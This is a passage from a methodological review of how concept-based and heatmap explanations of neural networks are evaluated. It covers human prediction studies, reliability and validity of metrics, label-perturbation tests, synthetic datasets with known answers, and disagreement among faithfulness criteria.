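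*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compares 14 language models with five human studies, none of them about concept explanations. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.65 with people's rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the studies ranked only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three items have a correlation of at least 0.5. Kenny and colleagues moved a biography-sorting task, from the same source as ConSim's, out of their main analysis because the models were already so good at it without help. They recommend using language models to complement human studies.

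In the most direct comparison, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people and a language model predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, with and without GPT-4's own written explanations. The language model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, when tossing a coin would match about half. With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Evaluators who ask participants only how well they understand a model could therefore mistake confidence for understanding.

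### Helpful but wrong, or right but useless

An explanation can help people predict a model's output without describing what the model computes. Suppose the animal classifier recognises polar bears by the snow around them, but the explanation gives "white fur" as the reason. Readers will predict the output "polar bear" for nearly every picture of one, and they will nearly always be right, because fur and snow appear together. Only a picture of a polar bear on grass would expose the error. Hong and Roth make the same reservation about their own results, since an explanation can be persuasive and useful without being faithful.

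The usual reply is that an explanation nobody can use has failed, however accurate it is. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a complete list of a classifier's parameters, which is entirely faithful but useless to a human reader. They also found that none of the faithfulness metrics they examined predicted which heatmaps would help people. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, proposes measuring how useful an explanation is for a specific task and type of user, because measuring how well it explains a model may be impossible.

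As the objection says, a high score isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful. People might respond to a placebo, so the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends checking faithfulness before testing people. Including altered inputs, like the bear on grass, also makes it harder for a wrong explanation to succeed. The reply is right that low scores are informative. If attentive readers had room to improve but predict no better with an explanation than without it, its developers can't claim that it helps people anticipate the model.

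Even a faithful explanation that helps people predict the model may not improve their decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats this kind of prediction as a minimal requirement that doesn't guarantee better teamwork between people and AI. In Nicolson's study of sonographers estimating the age of a pregnancy, explanations could reduce trust and performance when they didn't match how the sonographers made decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts said they gave little weight to the predictions of concept bottleneck models.

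### Required for some claims, optional for others

A common protocol should require a prediction test with people whenever authors claim that an explanation helps people understand or anticipate a model. The test should be optional when authors claim only to identify what a network computes, because completeness and importance relate more directly to that claim. Tests with language models are useful for choosing which methods to try on people, but the evidence doesn't yet justify using them instead of tests with people.

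For the animal classifier, the evaluators could pick two species that it often confuses, since Colin and colleagues limited their tests to two classes to keep the task manageable. Separate groups would study the real explanation, concepts from random directions, or no explanation, and then everyone would predict the classifier's outputs without an explanation in view. Thirty people per group is probably too few. If each person made 20 predictions, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be at least 5.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gain of 6 points. If the evaluators first screen methods by having a language model make the predictions, they should repeat the screening with several language models. When they hide the class names, they should also test those names as a rival explanation.

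## Checking the metrics against cases with known answers

The best way to test a metric is on a case where researchers already know what result it should give. Such cases are fairly easy to construct for claims about which pictures activate a unit, but much harder for claims about what a model uses. When the right answer is unknown, researchers can at least check whether a metric gives consistent results.

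### Reliability and validity

Li and colleagues used two criteria from psychological testing. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They checked seven measures of readability (how easily people can understand a concept) and seven of faithfulness. The faithfulness measures record how the model's output changes when a concept is shifted slightly or removed. Most of the analysis used 200 concepts from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters, though they report consistent results for other layers and for GPT-2.

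A reliable measure had to reach a correlation of 0.9 between two runs on the same concepts. It also had to reach 0.9 on Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistent the scores are across different batches of text. For J batches,

alpha = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the batches' variances / variance of the total scores).

Suppose three concepts score 1, 2 and 3 on the first of two batches. If they score the same on the second, alpha is 1. If they score 2, 1 and 3 instead, alpha is 0.67.

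Ten of the 14 measures passed. GPT-4's simulation score varied too much between runs. UCI and UMass, which count how often words occur together, varied too much between batches. So did one faithfulness measure, which calculates the change in prediction error after a tiny perturbation.

Li and colleagues point out that a measure that fails this test may only need more text. Alpha rises with the number of batches, and with the ten they used, an average correlation of 0.47 between batches is enough for an alpha of 0.9 if the batches vary equally.

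Reliability also turned out to be a poor guide to validity. Three people rated how readable the concepts were, and their ratings agreed well with each other. These are the correlations with their ratings of the texts that activate a concept:

| Measure | Reliable? | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of word embeddings | Yes | 0.68 |
| Distance between word embeddings | Yes | 0.27 |
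| GPT-4's simulation score | No | 0.70 |

The distance measure is consistent but mostly measures something other than readability. The GPT-4 score matches the ratings as well as the best reliable measure does, and averaging several runs might improve the match, since random error usually weakens a correlation. If the budget allows repeated runs, unreliability alone is not a good reason to drop the GPT-4 score.

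No human ratings exist for faithfulness, so Li and colleagues checked whether the faithfulness measures agree with each other. The average Kendall correlation was about 0.5, so two measures put a pair of concepts in the same order about three-quarters of the time. Agreement was higher between measures that alter the activations in the same way or record the same kind of output, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method, and measures that agree could also all be wrong in the same way.

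### Missing and extra labels

A stricter check makes a correct explanation worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng do this for metrics that score how well a description fits a unit's activations. The Missing Labels test deletes a random half of the concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds random labels to double their number, as if the description were too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

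Suppose 10 of 20,000 pictures show a lizard, and a unit activates on exactly those 10. With missing labels, only 5 of the 10 are labelled as lizards. With extra labels, all 10 are labelled as lizards, and so are 10 other pictures.

| Metric | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating pictures with the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision: share of labelled pictures that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
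| Accuracy: share of pictures where label and activation match | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.9995 |
| Overlap (IoU) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Recall can't detect the broad description, and precision can't detect the narrow one. Accuracy barely changes in either test because nearly all the pictures show no lizard and don't activate the unit.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every test. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The F1-score and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, so reporting both is redundant.

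They call two of the 13 metrics that failed borderline. One of the two missed the 90% mark by less than half a percentage point in a single test.

Most failures come from rare concepts. When a simulated unit activated on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the Extra Labels test. SAE features often activate on a far smaller share of inputs, so a metric that works for common concepts may be useless for these features.

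The choice of test samples can also make a good metric unreliable. Correlation detected extra labels for 99.9% of real units on a uniform sample of inputs. It did so for only 60% when the sample combined 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations with 25 random ones, a mix common in tests of language models. A protocol should therefore pair each approved metric with a sampling rule.

The results were essentially the same when the researchers used real broader categories instead of random extra labels. Broader categories are closer to the errors found in real descriptions, such as "animal" for a lizard unit, which are more systematic than random label changes.

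They also tested the metrics on units whose meaning they knew, such as final-layer units that each stand for one class. Here a metric scores 1 if it rates every correct description above every incorrect one. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the Missing Labels test, perhaps because few of the wrong descriptions were narrower versions of the right one. Passing both label tests is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show which metric is best. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, because both tests concern only what activates a unit.

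### Data built to have an answer

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can build the data themselves. Nicolson and colleagues list three questions that such a dataset should help to answer. Three kinds of synthetic data differ in how many they cover:

| Data | Does the network represent the concept? | Does it use the concept? | Can it separate the concept from others? |
|---|---|---|---|
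| Elements | Yes | Yes, if the model is accurate | Yes, by changing which concepts occur together |
| Objects pasted into scenes | Yes | Only by comparing two models | No |
| The shapes of Yeh and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the model is accurate | Not within one object |

Each object in Elements has several properties, including colour, shape, texture and position, and the researcher decides which combinations occur. In the data from Yeh and colleagues, each object stands for a single concept, its shape. Researchers can use that data to test whether a method finds the five shapes that matter, but not whether a vector for "red" also encodes "triangle". Generating an Elements image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered 3D shapes, which makes it practical to create a new version of Elements for each experiment.

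BAM is a dataset of objects pasted into photographs of scenes. Its creators train one model to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes. The model contrast score is the difference between a concept's scores in the two models. If "dog" scores 0.9 in the object model and 0.6 in the scene model, the contrast is 0.3, which is correctly positive because dogs should matter more to the object model. But nobody knows whether 0.6 is too high, because the scene model might make some use of the dogs. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, add that the test covers only BAM's own concepts and models.

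Even in Elements, the known answer needs checking. Nicolson and colleagues argue that an accurate model must be using the concepts that define its classes, but this holds only if no other concept can stand in for them. In the version where only triangles are red, any red striped shape must be a striped triangle, so a model could use red as a shortcut and make no mistakes on images that follow the same rule. The high TCAV score for red, which Nicolson and colleagues consider misleading, might then be partly right. Testing the model on red striped squares would help settle this, because a model that relies on red should mistake them for striped triangles.

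Changing one concept while keeping the others fixed is the most direct way to find out what a model uses. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar describe a model that uses only an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90% of cats are white and 90% of dogs are black. The model outputs 1 for white and 0 for black. Swapping each cat for a dog of the same colour doesn't change the output, so the causal concept effect, which is the average change in output after such a swap, is zero. TCAV may well still indicate that "cat" matters a great deal, because the model's average output is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs. The causal concept effect is easy to calculate when a program draws the pictures. For photographs, researchers need a generative model to produce the altered versions, and its errors affect the result.

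Synthetic data can also provide the correct location for an explanation. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) introduced an8Flower, a dataset in which the researchers control the feature that separates the classes, so they can generate a mask of the region that a heatmap should highlight.

### From synthetic data to photographs

Good results on synthetic data don't always carry over, because simple shapes are much easier to learn than features such as the clinical signs in skin lesions. A metric that does well on simple shapes therefore still needs further testing. But Nicolson and colleagues found the same kinds of problem in the synthetic Elements dataset and in photographs, including TCAV scores that conflict between layers, so a failure on simple shapes is good reason to distrust a metric on photographs.

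Planting a cue in real photographs is a useful intermediate step. In an experiment that Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar recount, Kim and colleagues added captions such as "cab" to photographs of objects and varied how often the captions were wrong. Some models trained on these photographs relied on the caption and others on the object, which the researchers determined by testing each model with only one of the two cues. They then asked 50 people to work out from explanations which cue a model used. With heatmaps, 52% were right, about the same as guessing, while people who saw TCAV scores were almost always right.

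This is good evidence that TCAV can detect a planted cue. It is an easy case, however, because the researchers already knew the two possible answers and tested both as concepts, whereas another analyst might not have thought to test for captions.

### Birds with labelled parts

Annotations of what people see in a photograph are another kind of known answer. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) used about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the centres of 12 body parts. They tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which scores each picture on 112 CAVs and uses a newly trained linear classifier to predict the species from those scores.

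Their global importance metric uses cosine similarity to compare a concept's weights across all species with the annotators' values for the same species. The scores ranged widely and many were negative, such as −0.63 for "black eye colour".

This metric is flawed because it can change even when the classifier's predictions don't. Suppose three species have annotated values of 1, 0 and 1 for a concept, and the classifier's weights for it are 2, −1 and 1. The similarity is 0.87. Subtracting 2 from every weight gives 0, −3 and −1, which lowers the similarity to −0.22 but changes no predictions, because the scores for all species shift equally. A negative value therefore doesn't prove that the classifier misuses a concept. Correlation, which subtracts the averages first, would be 0.94 in both cases.

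The concept existence metric measures how often the most important concepts are present in the picture. A concept's importance is its score multiplied by its weight for the predicted species. The top concept was present in 55% of correctly classified pictures and 49% of all test pictures. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct reasoning from a concept's absence. If "white throat" has a score of −2 in a picture and a weight of −3 for the species, it contributes +6, because the missing white throat counts in the species' favour, but the metric would still record an error. Evaluators should check the sign of each score and count the concept as correct if the explanation presents it as absent. They also need a chance level for comparison. If a typical bird had 30 of the 112 attributes, for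 example, a concept picked at random would be present 27% of the time.

The concept location metric checks whether the centre of the correct body part falls inside the most active region of the concept's heatmap. Aysel and colleagues tried three sizes for this region. The last column is the percentage expected if the centre were equally likely to be anywhere in the picture.

| Size of the region | Contains the centre, for the top concept | Chance |
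|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the picture | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 of the picture | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 of the picture | 59.0% | 50% |

The heatmaps are only slightly better than chance, and that advantage may exist only because birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph. One possible cause is that the maps come from the network's last convolutional stage, where each position can draw on a large part of the picture. A map for "grey leg" might therefore cover the whole bird even if the information came from the leg. The authors describe the three metrics as sanity checks, which don't directly measure how useful an explanation is.

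### A protocol that changes the methods it compares

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods from Visual Explanations*, set out to compare very different methods on a single scale. Their protocol has four main steps:

1. Extend each method so that it produces heatmaps.
2. Keep only the most active part of each heatmap.
3. Measure its overlap with regions that people have labelled, such as beaks or noses, and discard overlaps below a threshold.
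4. For each label, add up a method's overlaps and divide by the number of remaining heatmaps from all methods together.

The last step makes a method's score depend on the other methods in the comparison. Suppose method A has 40 heatmaps for "beak" and method B has 10, each with an overlap of 0.5. A scores 20 / 50 = 0.4 and B scores 5 / 50 = 0.1, although their heatmaps are equally accurate. Adding a third method with 50 heatmaps lowers A's score to 0.2. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers cover the same methods.

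The researchers compared VEBI, the method from *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, with the method of Yeh and colleagues and with ProtoPNet, a network designed to classify images by comparing them with learned prototypes. VEBI normally selects units from every convolutional layer, but the other two use only the last one, so the researchers restricted VEBI to that layer as well. The supplement from Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas shows that the original VEBI often chose units from the earliest layers in networks trained on faces, and mostly from late layers in those trained on birds. The restriction makes the comparison more equal, but on faces the method tested differs substantially from the one users would run.

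For each combination of method and network, the researchers also tried ten heatmap cut-offs and used the one with the highest coverage, meaning the greatest overlap with the labelled regions. Every method gets the same advantage, but the scores show only its best case, and different methods came out ahead at different cut-offs. Choosing the cut-off on separate images would remove the selection bias. Reporting coverage at every cut-off would show whether the ranking of methods depends on that choice.

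VEBI ranked first for four of the six combinations of network and dataset. Oramas also helped to develop VEBI, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Is a human label the right standard?

The explanations with the lowest coverage on the bird photographs highlighted leaves and plants in the background. Under the protocol, these count as the worst explanations, but if the network recognises a species partly by its habitat, they could be among the most faithful. A method that always highlighted the bird would score better and hide any reliance on the background. Overlap with human labels can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a model that uses the wrong evidence.

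Human labels are still the right standard for a concept's name. A user who reads "white throat" will take it as a claim about the bird's throat, and annotators can check whether the throat is white. Evaluators need a separate test for what the model uses. They can change the picture, for instance by replacing the leaves with another background, and see whether the prediction changes. A benchmark with labelled parts should therefore report its results as agreement with human labels, not as faithfulness.

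### Why sound criteria can disagree

Even tests that look only at the model's behaviour can rank explanations in opposite orders. Take the earlier network that recognises a police van by either its logo or its lettering. Suppose its score is 0.8 if it sees at least one of them, plus 0.2 if it sees the shape of a van. A complete picture scores 1.0. Two explanations each name one concept:

| Explanation | Score with only this concept visible | Score with this concept removed |
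|---|---|---|
| Logo | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Shape | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The logo is the better explanation if a good explanation should be enough for the prediction, while the shape is better if removing a good explanation should lower the score. Both tests give correct results about the network, and no further measurement would show which one truly measures faithfulness.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that such conflicts are to be expected. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but an explanation such as "logo" doesn't specify what it claims. It could mean that the logo is enough to produce the prediction, that the prediction depends on it, or that it matters more than anything else. An evaluator has to choose which claim to test, then decide which altered inputs to compare with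 the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results.

They distinguish this from disagreement that arises because researchers hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or measure the same quantity with different amounts of error. They find that the eight criteria they reconstruct differ mainly in the choice of claim and comparisons. These criteria apply to heatmaps and other explanations based on input features, and the authors don't test concept-based explanations. The argument should extend to them, however, because a list of concepts can also be read as making any of these claims. It also suggests another way to interpret the moderate agreement that Li and colleagues found, since some of those faithfulness measures may be testing different claims.

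The purpose of an explanation can help decide between criteria. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, the basis of ConceptSHAP, split the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a rejection letter with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter. Shapley values suit someone who wants to divide responsibility for the score, but the effect of changing one factor would be more useful to an applicant looking for an error worth correcting.

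A metric can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. If the claim is that a description fits a unit's activations, recall is a poor test because it can't detect a description that is too broad. Similarly, a trained surrogate that scores random concepts above a perfect explanation is wrong under any definition of completeness.

A single standard score for faithfulness would therefore test only one claim. For the animal classifier, the evaluators could write the claim next to each score, such as "these 16 concepts are enough to recover the class probabilities" or "removing the top concept lowers the class score". Before using a metric, they would check that it gives the right result on a case built for that claim with a known answer. If the ranking of two methods then reversed from one claim to another, averaging the scores would hide a real difference between the explanations.
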